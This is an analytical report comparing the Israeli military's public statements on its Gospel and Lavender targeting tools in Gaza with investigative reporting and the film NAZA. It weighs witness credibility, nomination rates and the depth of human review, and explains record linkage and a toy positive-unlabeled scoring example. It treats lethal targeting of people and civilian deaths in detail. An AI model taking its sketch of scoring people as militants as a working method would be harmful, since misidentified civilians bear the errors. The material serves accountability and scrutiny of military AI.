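# Gospel and Lavender: the Israeli military's account of its targeting tools compared with investigative reporting

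## What the two tools are for and what validating a target means

Gospel and Lavender are data-processing tools that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used in its intelligence work on the Gaza Strip. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other physical objects, and Lavender deals with people. Both became widely known during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of October 7, 2023, when journalists reported that the IDF was relying on them to supply targets for a very fast bombing campaign.

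The IDF and the journalists disagree about how much of the targeting decision was left to the tools. The IDF (2024), in a public explanation updated in October 2026, calls them "merely tools" that help analysts with cross-referencing, which means linking records about the same person or object from several intelligence sources. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reports that six Israeli intelligence officers told him personnel treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". Both accounts place a person between the software's output and the strike, but they differ on what that person examined and whether the examination could have exposed a mistake.

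### From raw intelligence to a strike

The IDF's rules for identifying targets are in a standard operating procedure (SOP) of its Intelligence Directorate, which binds every intelligence officer. The IDF has not published the SOP. American and NATO doctrine is public, and although it does not govern Israeli practice, it names steps that the IDF describes only briefly. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's manual on joint targeting, divides the work into six phases, from the commander's aims to an assessment after the strike. *JP 3-60* (2018), the American counterpart, gives more detail on the lists a target moves through.

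The IDF says the tools draw on satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources, airborne and ground sensors, enemy documents and open sources. It says analysts assess and categorize this material before the tools use it. That is reassuring, but it also means that an analyst's earlier mistake can enter the software as an ordinary record.

Nomination is the act of putting forward a person or object as a possible target. In the American system a nomination opens an electronic folder, where staff gather the intelligence, planning and legal material on the target. Once the folder meets a quality standard, staff move the target to a list of candidates that nobody has yet validated. (American officers also "nominate" at a later point, when they propose an already validated target for attack in a given period. Here the word has only the earlier meaning.)

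The next step is validation, which means checking that a nominated target is what it is said to be and that the military may lawfully attack it. American doctrine splits this into vetting and validation proper. In vetting, intelligence agencies help establish whether the staff have characterized the target correctly. In validation proper, a board or similar body tests the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. NATO also holds a Target Validation Board, and its targeting staff consult legal advisers while they develop the target. In the IDF's account, an analyst identifies the target and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification.

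The legal part of validation depends on the factual part, because a lawyer can apply the definition of a lawful target correctly to a file that identifies the wrong person. Under the SOP, as the IDF summarizes it, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organized armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. An object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.

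Strike planning covers the choice of weapon, the timing and the expected harm. IDF procedures call for feasible precautions, and officers must assess proportionality separately for each strike by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. An operational commander decides whether to strike, considering operational, policy, humanitarian and legal matters. The IDF stresses that the officers who identify targets do not make this decision, but the commander relies on them for information about who or what the target is.

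A target may be checked once more before the weapon is released. The Jerusalem Post (2023), whose reporter visited the IDF's target bank (its store of prepared targets) before the war, described a recheck close to the time of attack to make sure that the military object was still there, that its character was still similar, and that no new civilians were present. This recheck is meant to catch changes. It might also expose an original error if somebody takes a fresh look at the place, but not if they only confirm the old coordinates.

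After the strike, NATO staff assess the physical damage and the effect on the enemy, and *AJP-3.9* also requires a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. Most of this work assesses whether the attack succeeded. Casualty tracking is the part that could reveal a mistaken identity in time to inform the next nomination. The IDF includes no such step in its public explanation, which ends with the strike.

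### When nominations multiply

Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff until early 2023, gave the best-known figures for how quickly the IDF came to produce targets. In Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, an interview from 2023, he described a targeting directorate with hundreds of soldiers and AI tools. He said the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that in the fighting of May 2021 the directorate generated 100 new ones every day.

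This comparison is between rates of nomination. It does not describe a rise in strikes, and Kochavi himself added that the IDF attacked half of the new targets. The strike figures in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation of November 2023, make the difference plain:

| Operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
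| May 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| October 7 to November 10, 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The IDF was already striking more than a hundred targets a day in 2014, five years before it set up the directorate, so 50 a year cannot have been its rate of attack. The directorate's new targets also did not account for most of the strikes in 2021. If it had produced 100 on each of the eleven days and half had been attacked, that would make 550 of the 1,500. The rest presumably came from files the IDF had prepared earlier.

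At 100 targets a day, a year's total would be 730 times the earlier 50. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, an article of October 2026, gives this as an increase of 72,900 percent, with the caution that it concerns production alone. But the calculation compares a few days of war with a whole year, and perhaps a year with unusually few targets, since in +972 Magazine's translation Kochavi said only that "there were times" when the figure was 50. He had claimed a smaller increase in a speech in November 2022. According to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’*, he said then that a year's worth of targets now took a month or two, depending on the arena, which is a six- to twelvefold rise. The Jerusalem Post's figures give a tenfold rise, from about 10 targets found and approved in ten days before 2019 to about 100. Roughly tenfold is therefore the safer estimate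 for routine work. Kochavi used "a machine" to describe the directorate as a whole, so the 100 a day was the output of soldiers and software together.

In earlier rounds of fighting, the IDF tended to run short of targets. A 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham identifies as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200, blamed a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them. Software that finds possible targets eases the first problem, but people must still decide which to approve, and a tenfold rise in nominations gives them more to review.

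The Jerusalem Post reported that the time needed to "incriminate" a new target, meaning to put together the case against it, had fallen from 24 hours to three minutes. At that rate, one soldier could assemble 160 cases in an eight-hour shift. If checking each case took an hour, it would take twenty colleagues working the same shift to check them all.

A military in this position can add checkers, shorten the checks or check only some of the targets. Under American doctrine, vetting is optional and meant for targets at high risk of mischaracterization, because vetting everything "significantly strains" the agencies and draws effort away from the doubtful cases. The IDF's stated rule, by contrast, requires an analyst to thoroughly explore every Gospel suggestion that is to become a target, and an authorized officer to approve it. If the IDF keeps to that rule while nominations multiply, it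 has to add staff or spend less time on each target.

The public figures do not establish whether checks became less thorough as the pace of targeting rose. The Jerusalem Post reported 200 trained targeting soldiers at the site. If they worked eight-hour shifts and had no other duties, they could have spent 16 staff hours on each of 100 targets a day, so the pace of May 2021 does not by itself prove that the checks were not thorough. In autumn 2023, when there were 429 strikes a day, the same staff would have had less than four hours for each. However, the size of the wartime staff is not public, and many of those targets may have been old ones.

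Accounts of the pace from people who worked there are more telling, but harder to verify. One anonymous source from the directorate told +972 Magazine that there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Staff judged that way would shorten their checks even when they had time for longer ones.

The IDF responds that faster tools improve checks because analysts see more of the relevant intelligence sooner. Noah Sylvia, a research analyst at the London defence institute RUSI, accepts in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025) that well-tested software could give analysts a far more rigorous picture of a possible target, but concludes that the IDF used it to expand and speed up its targeting instead. An admiring article in the Jerusalem Post conceded that the change could bring more errors or lower standards. It reported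 that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever, but gave no error rate that would let readers judge.

### What both sides accept about the tools

Gospel combines large amounts of data from separate datasets and suggests physical objects that may be connected to an armed group. The IDF says it first used Gospel in operations in 2021. Nobody disputes that the tool is fast. In a statement of November 2, 2023, quoted by +972 Magazine, the IDF spokesperson said that it helped to "produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF and the investigative reporters also agree that its output is a recommendation and that a person looks at it before an attack.

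Lavender combines information from several intelligence sources about people in Gaza whom the IDF connects with Hamas or with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Intelligence personnel use it to help identify members. The IDF's and reporters' accounts agree on little beyond this. The IDF calls Lavender a database, while reporters' sources describe a system that scores people as suspected militants. Sylvia classes both tools as decision-support systems, meaning software that assists a human decision, and notes that the IDF has not given outsiders the access they would need to establish exactly how the tools work.

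### Three meanings of "checking"

Defenders of the process say people checked the targets, while critics say they hardly did. "Checking" can mean activities that differ greatly in how likely they are to find a mistake. To see the difference, suppose a Hamas fighter stops using a phone number and the phone company later reassigns it to a schoolteacher.

Checking can mean linking records. Software finds the phone number from the fighter's file in last week's location data and at a certain address, and links the three. The links are correct because the number is the same each time. The new material makes the file look stronger, but all of it depends on the original assumption that the phone belongs to the fighter.

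Validating a target can also mean that a person reviews the result. An analyst who listens to recent calls may notice signs that someone else is using the phone, such as a different voice or conversations all about homework, but one who sees only a summary will find records that agree with one another. A review's value therefore depends on what the analyst sees and how long he has to examine it. One of Abraham's sources said he usually spent about 20 seconds.

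An independent check meets a stricter standard: its errors do not come from the same data, labels or reasoning as the nomination it tests. For example, an informant who knows the fighter by sight, and has not heard what the software suggested, might report that the fighter lives across town. The informant could also be wrong, but has no particular reason to make the same mistake as the software about the same man.

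In the IDF's account of Gospel, an analyst considers the tool's suggestion by "independently examining" its basis and validity, using the sources behind it and any relevant additional sources. This wording requires a human review in which the analyst forms his own judgement, but he may base that judgement on the same records that led to the suggestion and consider other evidence only where he finds it relevant. The approving officer adds another person's judgement, but nothing in the IDF's description requires that officer to consult a second source.

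Later steps can stop an attack without correcting the mistake. Elisha Ben Kimon's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza Targets Rejected to Protect Civilians and Hostages* cites Israeli defense sources who say that approvers rejected hundreds of potential targets over proportionality concerns or the possible presence of hostages. If that is right, approval was more than a formality, at least in the period they describe. But both grounds concern the people around the target. A commander might spare the schoolteacher's building to protect the neighbours and never learn that the target was a schoolteacher. His name would then stay on the list, and he could still be attacked later.

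The question for each step, from the first linked record to the assessment after the strike, is therefore whether information other than the material that produced a wrong nomination could have exposed the error. This is narrower than asking whether a human took part.

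## Who is speaking, and where the two accounts contradict each other

Almost everything the public knows about these checks comes from the two sides of the dispute. IDF spokespeople describe the rules on behalf of the institution, while soldiers and officers describe their own work to journalists, who withhold their names. There is no public record of how long analysts spent on their targets, so the weight of a claim depends heavily on who made it and which weeks they were describing.

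### The official statements

Early in the war the IDF advertised the speed of its tools. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, it offered a glimpse of its "target factory" in a November 2023 press release. Its November 2 statement credited Gospel's fast pace to "automatic tools", and an official identified by +972 Magazine only as a senior intelligence official added that the resulting strikes did "minimal damage to non-combatants". Four weeks later a former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that Gospel had made possible a "mass assassination factory". Both sides were then describing mass production of targets, but they disagreed about its quality.

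When Abraham revealed Lavender in April 2024, the IDF began to emphasize human control rather than speed. Its spokesperson told Abraham that the IDF did not use artificial intelligence to incriminate people, and that these were "auxiliary tools" for the officers who made that judgment. In a longer reply to the Guardian, the IDF wrote that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database", and not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives "or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is the easiest official denial to test, because it concerns what the software does and a single design document could refute it. Much of the rest of the reply describes what analysts and commanders are required to do.

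In its long public explanation of June 18, 2024, which calls Lavender a "general-purpose database", the IDF rejects what it describes as a media claim that AI selects targets autonomously. This does not answer Abraham's main point, because his sources described a soldier who approved each target but checked almost nothing. The IDF also writes that the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own", although in November 2023, seven months earlier, it had praised automatic tools for producing targets. The two statements are compatible if "targets" in the earlier one meant candidates for an analyst to examine, but the IDF does not explain why its wording changed.

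The explanation also omits the IDF's earlier flat denial that it uses software to predict who is a terrorist. The IDF says instead that nobody may identify a person as a terrorist solely because he is included in Lavender. Although omitting the denial does not withdraw it, the newer wording would fit a system that scores people, provided that an analyst also relies on something besides the score.

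In December 2024 the New York Times and the Washington Post published their own investigations. The IDF wrote in its reply to the Times that the fighting after October 7 had "required an immediate adjustment of the relevant operational regulations". It told the Post, whose article the NZ Herald republished, that its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

The IDF made its latest statements in response to *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. The film premiered in Venice on September 10, 2026 (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, Reuters). The next day the IDF "categorically" rejected the allegations. It objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were, or even whether they had served, and that some of their claims concerned strategy that junior soldiers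 would not know about. Its only comment on AI was that people, not AI, select and approve strikes.

No one from the military had yet seen the whole film. A representative then attended a screening in Bologna, and on October 1 the IDF published a response of ten pages in English and seventeen in Hebrew. JTA, a Jewish news agency, calls the English text the IDF's first detailed response. In it, the IDF made claims about the past as well as about its current rules. *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, Fabian's article for the Times of Israel, quotes the IDF as writing that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike". The IDF conceded that "deficiencies and errors" had occurred during the war but did not link any of them to the tools.

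The IDF published its explanation in June 2024 and updated it on October 19, 2026. The page doesn't list what changed, so it can't reliably show what the IDF was saying in 2024. At least the main sentences on Lavender are older than the update, because *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, a Times of Israel analysis published before it, quotes them.

### The reporting

+972 Magazine's investigation of November 30, 2023, dealt mainly with Gospel and the choice of buildings to bomb. It drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including air force personnel. Several spoke from experience of earlier wars. One security official contrasted the rules "in my time" with those of the current war, which he prefaced with "To my understanding". He had seen the old practice first-hand and was passing on what he had gathered about the new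 one. The source from the targeting directorate who complained of having no time was describing their own work, so they are a stronger witness to its pace.

Abraham had better-placed sources for the Lavender article of April 3, 2024. All six officers had served during the war, and he writes that all had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. "A." worked in a target operation room, "B." was a senior officer who used Lavender, and "C." worked with several of the automated programs. One source had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender.

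Some of the six officers defended what they described. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another argued that a senior commander's file justified an officer's time but a junior militant's did not, even if some attacks were mistaken as a result. Because these officers were not complaining about the check, they had less reason than a disillusioned officer to falsely describe it as superficial.

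Not every claim in the article comes from all six sources. Abraham attributes the figure of 37,000 marked people to four of them and the limits on civilian deaths for junior targets to two. The figure of 20 seconds per target comes only from B., who was describing his own work. The wider claim, that soldiers only had to make sure the marked person was a man, comes from "sources" in the plural.

The article covers a short period. According to the sources, permission to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, around October 21, 2023, after intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred targets by hand. Before that, Lavender was an auxiliary tool, which is close to the IDF's description of it. The end of the period is less clear. An opinion piece in the Jewish Chronicle, hostile to *NAZA*, points out that by April 2024 Abraham himself wrote that the army was "no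 longer mass-generating junior human targets" for bombing in homes. It adds that the New York Times found that the targeting rules tightened significantly from early November 2023. The disputed practice may therefore have lasted only a few weeks, although they fell in an exceptionally deadly part of the war.

The Guardian's article on Lavender, published at the same time as +972 Magazine's, was not an independent check on Abraham's reporting. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the Guardian had received the six officers' accounts, as given to Abraham, before +972 Magazine published. If one of the six misremembered or exaggerated, both outlets would have repeated the error.

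Some material in the April article does not depend on the six sources. Abraham and his colleagues obtained footage and slides of a lecture that "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. Israeli media reported on the lecture at the time, before the dispute over Lavender began. It can therefore serve as evidence about the software, but not about how soldiers used it after October 7.

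For *NAZA*, Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 people, most of them intelligence personnel, on Tel Aviv rooftops at night, and altered their faces and voices. An NPR review, WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'*, notes that +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian had already published much of what the interviewees say. The 24 may therefore include some of the six witnesses from 2024. Nobody outside the production knows whether they do, so the two numbers should not be added to make thirty.

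Other newspapers offer firmer support for narrower claims. The Guardian's spokesperson told JTA that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Associated Press had confirmed the use of AI-driven systems and "the loosening of safeguards to protect civilians". The Jewish Chronicle objects that nobody disputes the use of AI-assisted systems, and that the Times and Abraham interpret some of the same casualty figures quite differently. But the Chronicle, one of the film's harshest critics, agrees with its makers that the Times described an initial loosening of safeguards, and it says the Post raised valid concerns about their weakening.

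Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the technology and found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and "inexact approximations". If that is right, human checks were even more important, but the finding does not show whether analysts carried them out.

### The quarrel over the witnesses in *NAZA*

The IDF mainly objects that the film's witnesses were not in a position to describe the whole targeting process. In its October 1 response, which Fabian quotes at length, it says the witnesses "usually refer to only limited, initial stages." The IDF argues that operational bodies handle planning and approval, and that the filmmakers leave out the planners who try to reduce civilian harm, the lawyers who review proposed strikes and the commanders who approve or reject them.

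The strength of this objection depends on the claim. An analyst may know only what a file proposed, and never learn that a commander later changed the plan or called it off. If he tells an interviewer that the army accepted a certain number of civilian deaths, the IDF can reasonably ask how he knew. But if he describes how he checked a person whom Lavender had marked, he is talking about his own job. The IDF itself insists that only authorized intelligence officers identify targets. The people who worked at the "initial stages" are therefore better witnesses to what happened there than a lawyer or commander who saw the finished file.

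The IDF's two replies are also in some tension. In September it said outsiders could not verify whether the witnesses had served, and in October it described which stages of the work they knew. It presumably inferred this from what they said on screen, which is reasonable, but then it cannot be sure about any particular speaker.

The Times of Israel criticizes the film on other grounds. The film gives no age, pseudonym or military role for most speakers, and their altered voices make them hard to tell apart. The 24 speakers also discuss different subjects, including an AI system, the burning of homes and diplomacy. Separate allegations do not corroborate one another, and the newspaper often could not tell whether a claim had more than one witness. It found at least one witness on Lavender, whose figures differ from the 2024 figures. This interviewee says that a strike based on Lavender's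 analysis killed an elderly woman and her family, but the film gives no date, place or second source for the strike.

The newspaper also compared the Hebrew speech with the English subtitles. In one place a soldier says that "Ahmad and his entire family" are in a house, but in the subtitle they are about to die. In another, a hesitant remark about "an approval of, like, 500 for a single person" becomes a definite statement about an approval to kill 500. Viewers who don't understand Hebrew therefore get a more certain account than some of the speakers gave. This matters because how certain an analyst sounds is often the best clue to whether he saw something or only heard about it. The changes do not show that the witnesses were lying.

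The IDF also complains that the filmmakers never asked it about their specific allegations before release, and the Times of Israel agrees that this departs from standard practice. JTA notes that the Guardian, which produced the film, did not say in its reply whether the filmmakers had asked for a detailed response. +972 Magazine did print IDF replies in its 2023 and 2024 articles.

The Guardian responded to the rest of the criticism by saying that the film drew on three years of reporting and interviews with more than 100 sources familiar with IDF systems, including senior commanders who took part in authorizing strikes. It said that the people on screen were not all junior officers from the early stages, and that some had worked in operations and in "the final authorization process". It called its checks on their credibility rigorous and cited leaked classified documents, detailed verification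 of specific strikes, and confidential sources who do not appear in the film.

This is a substantial answer to the charge that nobody tested the testimony, but the public still has to trust the Guardian's editors, who have seen material that viewers cannot. The Jewish Chronicle also argues that how many of the 24 took part in final decisions matters less than whether those were the people who made the most serious allegations about such decisions. If an analyst repeated something he had heard, it argues, a hundred other sources would not make him an eyewitness. The piece allows that they might still show that what he had heard was true, so its complaint is about how the film presents him.

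A caption could protect a source and still give his general role, the month he is talking about, and whether he did, saw or heard about what he describes. Abraham's April 2024 article came closer to this by using letters to distinguish some of his sources and giving the number of sources behind several claims. It is better evidence than the film of what analysts checked, although it is older and has fewer witnesses.

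Some of the IDF's defenders speak under their own names. The Jewish Chronicle cites Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who published a rebuttal based on his experience of strike discussions during the war. His evidence is about how commanders and their advisers discussed strikes. To contradict B. about the 20 seconds, he would also need to have seen the analysts at work.

### Rules on paper and work in October 2023

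Much of the IDF's account consists of rules, while Abraham's sources describe what they did, so the two can both be true if the rules weren't followed. The SOP may have demanded a full examination in October 2023 while B. listened for a man's voice and moved on to the next file.

Abraham's sources, however, said that the army gave "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists and that the protocol was to check the target's sex. They did not say that they were breaking the rules. If their account is true, somebody with authority had changed what the staff had to do, at least for suspected junior militants.

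The IDF's explanation is compatible with this, since it says that the regulations "in force" do not let technology identify targets in place of people, and that the IDF reviews and updates the SOP as needed. Even if the explanation already included all of this wording in June 2024, it would describe the regulations eight months after the weeks in dispute. The IDF does not mention the sample check or say how long an analyst spent on a file that autumn, either in the explanation or in its reply to the Guardian.

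If soldiers ignored a rule that remained in force, supervision failed, and senior officers may not have known. If commanders waived the rule, the lack of a check was policy, and there should be an order or a message from late October 2023 recording the waiver.

The IDF has admitted that some rules changed in those weeks. The change it described to the New York Times concerned forces on the ground, not analysts, so it does not confirm Abraham's account. It does show that operational regulations could change very quickly under the pressure of October 2023. It is also consistent with the IDF's assurance to the Guardian that its legal policy on who is a lawful target "did not change during the course of the war", because a military can keep its definition of a target and still change how much evidence an officer needs before applying it.

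### Where the accounts cannot both be right

The two accounts disagree over whether software scores people on how likely they are to be militants. Abraham's sources say that Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza such a score, from 1 to 100, while the IDF told the Guardian that it uses no system that tries to predict whether someone is a militant. The argument over whether Lavender is a "database" or an "AI system" is mostly about words, since a database can store these scores too. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes a passage in which the Guardian calls it an "AI-powered database".

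A lecture at Tel Aviv University counts against the IDF's denial that it uses systems to predict who is a militant. Colonel Yoav described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people make the final decisions. According to Abraham, the IDF first used the colonel's system in May 2021, while the sources said that Lavender was developed for the war that began in 2023. The colonel may therefore have been describing a different system, but the IDF's denial covered every system of this kind. The denial is consistent with the lecture only if ranking people by their likeness to militants does not count as predicting who is a militant, or if the IDF had stopped using such systems by April 2024.

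The other clear contradiction concerns civilian harm. Speaking of junior militants, A. said that officers could accept a fixed number of civilian deaths "even without special permission". The IDF replied in October 2026 that its directives "have never granted automatic authorization" of this kind. "Never" includes October 2023, so A. and the IDF disagree about the rule itself, not only about how people followed it. The IDF says that such numbers determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the filmmakers mistook them for permissions. If so, A., who worked under these rules, made the same mistake when he described them in 2024.

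The table below lists the direct contradictions first, then one case that depends on dates, then the pairs of claims that can both be true.

| Question | The IDF | Reporters and their sources | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the IDF use software to predict who is a militant? | No (April 2024) | Yes, Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza | No |
| Did the rules ever allow a fixed number of civilian deaths without a separate assessment of each strike? | Never | Yes, for junior militants in the first weeks | No |
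| Did analysts have to examine the evidence behind a Lavender result? | Yes, under the regulations "in force" | No, from about two weeks into the war | Only if commanders waived the rule or it came later |
| Did analysts examine that evidence in practice? | The SOP obliges them to | Often they checked only that the target was a man | Yes, if practice departed from the rule |
| Is Lavender a database? | Yes | Yes, one that uses AI | Yes |
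| Is Lavender a list of people to attack? | No, inclusion does not make anyone a target | Officers copied names from its lists into tracking software | Yes, if staff treated the list as more than it officially was |
| Who approved the strikes? | Only people | People, sometimes after about 20 seconds | Yes |
| Did the rules change after October 7? | Operational regulations did, the legal definition of a target did not | Officers loosened checks and limits on civilian harm | Partly, since the IDF denies some of the changes |
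| Did anyone review civilian harm after strikes? | Yes, in hundreds of incidents | The film suggests not | Yes, if the reviews never reached the analysts |
| What did the witnesses in *NAZA* see? | Usually only the early stages | Some took part in final authorization | Yes |

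## How the tools turn linked records into suggestions

To propose a target, software has to match scattered records to one person or building, derive measurable characteristics from the records, compare people or buildings by those characteristics, and show somebody the result. The IDF's description of Lavender covers little beyond the matching. Public knowledge of the disputed scoring comes mainly from Abraham's sources, Colonel Yoav's lecture and a book by the commander of Unit 8200.

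### Matching records to a person or a building

Intelligence records contain different kinds of identifying information. An intercepted call has a phone number, a drone image has a place and a time, and a captured document may have only a nickname. Record linkage means deciding which of these records concern the same person. Some matches rely on an identifier that should be unique, such as a phone number. Without one, software can compare several weaker clues, such as a name, a father's name and a neighbourhood, and accept the match if enough of them agree.

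Most of what the IDF says about Lavender concerns this step. It describes Lavender as a database that "organizes and cross-references layers of several existing intelligence sources", and says it regularly updates the database and verifies the data. The IDF does not say whether verifying means confirming that someone entered a phone number correctly or that the man who carries the phone today is the man in the file.

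Matching records by name or by phone can identify the wrong person. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender sometimes marked residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. One source said people in Gaza constantly changed phones during the war, lost them, or gave them to a friend or a wife, so nobody could fully rely on the automatic link between a number and a person. For the same reason, Human Rights Watch objects to treating a phone as a stand-in for its owner.

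When a phone changes hands, the software can misidentify its new user or put its previous owner in the wrong place. If a fighter gives his phone to his brother, the brother's calls come from a number with a long history of contact with other fighters, so he may receive a high score. Or the software may correctly identify the fighter but place him at his brother's house, which is then bombed. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, told Abraham that people often died because a target had passed on his phone, and that this accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. If he is right, better scoring would have prevented few of them.

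The Lieber Institute cites whistleblowers who said that facial recognition systems in Gaza misidentified civilians as wanted Hamas militants, which led to wrongful arrests. There is no public evidence that these systems supplied data to Lavender.

To suggest a building as a target, software must connect it with an armed group. +972 Magazine's sources sorted the targets struck in Gaza into four categories: ordinary military targets such as rocket launchers; tunnels; high-rises and public buildings; and the homes of suspected militants. A rocket launcher may be visible from the air, but a home becomes a target only because of who lives there, so if the record about the resident is wrong, the building is wrongly identified too. Abraham's sources said that surveillance systems could link people to family houses automatically. A faulty record about a person could therefore affect both Lavender,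 which deals with people, and Gospel, which deals with buildings.

A correct link can also mean very little. One former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it, so anyone looking for a reason to target a high-rise would find one.

### From records to features

A feature is a measurable characteristic that software derives from records, such as how many calls a person makes to a certain number in a month. The 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, whom Human Rights Watch names as Yossi Sariel, gives examples of features that could raise a person's rating, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. Sariel writes that people choose the features at first and that the software later finds others, eventually using "hundreds and thousands" of them. He was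 proposing a "target machine" and does not mention Lavender, which may have used other features.

None of the habits on the list is a hostile act. They are clues only if militants have them more often than other people do, and war can change how common they are. On October 13, 2023, the IDF ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. By the end of November, 1.7 million people, about three quarters of the population, had been displaced, according to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine. Repeated changes of address might have helped identify militants in September, but by then they were common among civilians too. If Lavender kept using this feature as it had before the war, displaced civilians would have looked more suspicious until someone adjusted it.

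Software can also misread the records it derives features from. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reports that Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, as code for a bomb. An internal audit found that Unit 8200's system could not tell these conversations from ones about actual watermelons. The audit also counts in the unit's favour, because it shows that staff tested at least some of their software and found faults. It is not publicly known whether Lavender used anything from this language system.

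### The lecture on finding new suspects

In his February 2023 lecture, Colonel Yoav explained how his centre used features to find people. According to his summary, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, his staff took "original subgroups", calculated their close circle of personal connections and then the relevant features, ranked the results and set thresholds. They then used feedback from intelligence officers to improve the algorithm.

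The search therefore began with people the unit already knew about and moved outward through their contacts. It could turn up a militant's cousins and colleagues, but probably not someone who knew nobody on the starting list. Lavender reportedly rated almost everyone in Gaza, which is another sign that it may not have been the system the colonel described.

Israeli outlets disagreed about what the colonel's system was for. In Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he says that it locates dangerous people "based on the input of a list of previously incriminated people". Ynetnews reported that he described a system that finds dangerous people within a pool fed into it, and that picked the leaders of rocket units out of a large pool of known militants. In that account, the software only sorted people whom the IDF already considered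 militants. Israel Defense's version is more likely to be right, because Human Rights Watch quotes the presentation as describing a tool "for finding new terrorists", and the slides that Abraham obtained show software rating other Palestinians by their similarity to Hamas operatives.

The colonel said that AI tools had helped produce 200 new targets during the fighting of May 2021, and that the IDF had used them to target at least two Hamas commanders. Kochavi's daily figure would imply 1,100 new targets for the whole operation, more than five times as many, so finding people by software was still a small part of target production. According to Israel Defense, the colonel also said that the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. None of the three news reports gives an error rate for the people it found.

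The unit updated its systems about 150 times during the operation because, as the colonel put it, the war produced "a lot of edge cases". This counts against a criticism in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which found no indication that the IDF corrected such a model while using it. In 2021, at least, staff seem to have done so often. But frequent changes make a system harder to evaluate, because test results for one version may not hold for the version in use a week later.

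The value of officers' feedback depends on how carefully they check the evidence. An officer who rejects a name after examining the evidence gives the software useful information, but one who approves a wrong name after a glance gives it a false confirmation. If that name were then added to the list of known militants, the software would also begin to rate the man's friends and relatives as more suspicious.

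### Learning from known militants

Human Rights Watch believes the colonel was describing Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. It identifies the method as "positive unlabeled learning". The positives are people whom intelligence staff already class as militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, meaning nobody has established whether they are militants. The method exists because this unlabelled group contains undiscovered militants as well as civilians, so Human Rights Watch is mistaken when it at one point treats "unlabeled" as another word for "negative".

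An invented village of ten residents shows how this works. Four are militants, and the army knows about two of them. The software has the information in the middle three columns but not the last.

| Resident | In a chat group with a known militant | Changes phones often | On the army's list | Who they really are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Militants |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Militant |
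| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Civil defence worker |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Cousin of a militant |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Phone dealer |
| 7 | No | No | No | Militant |
| 8, 9 and 10 | No | No | No | Civilians |

The software starts with what the known militants have in common. Residents 1 and 2 both share a chat group with a known militant and change phones often. Four residents fit this profile and two of them are on the army's list, so a person with the profile has a 50 percent chance of being on the list.

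The chance that such a person is a militant should be higher, because the army does not know every militant. One standard correction is to divide by the share of all militants who are on the list:

P(militant | profile) = P(on the list | profile) ÷ P(on the list | militant)

If the army correctly estimates that it knows half of the militants, the result is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, or a score of 100. Residents 3 and 4 both get this score. Resident 3 is an undiscovered militant, the kind of person the method is meant to find, but Resident 4 is a civil defence worker. Resident 7, a careful militant who keeps one phone and stays out of chat groups, gets the lowest score in the village. Residents 5 and 6 would also get the lowest score in this crude version, although most real software would give them an intermediate score for having one of the two features.

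The calculation is also wrong about the group as a whole, because it implies that all four people with the profile are militants when only three are. The formula works only if the known militants are typical of all militants. In the village they were not, because the army had found two who behaved conspicuously and missed one who did not.

Lavender may have had the same problem. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the militants it knew best were presumably more senior or more active than the people it wanted the software to find. The scores would also depend on whom the army had counted as a militant when it drew up the list.

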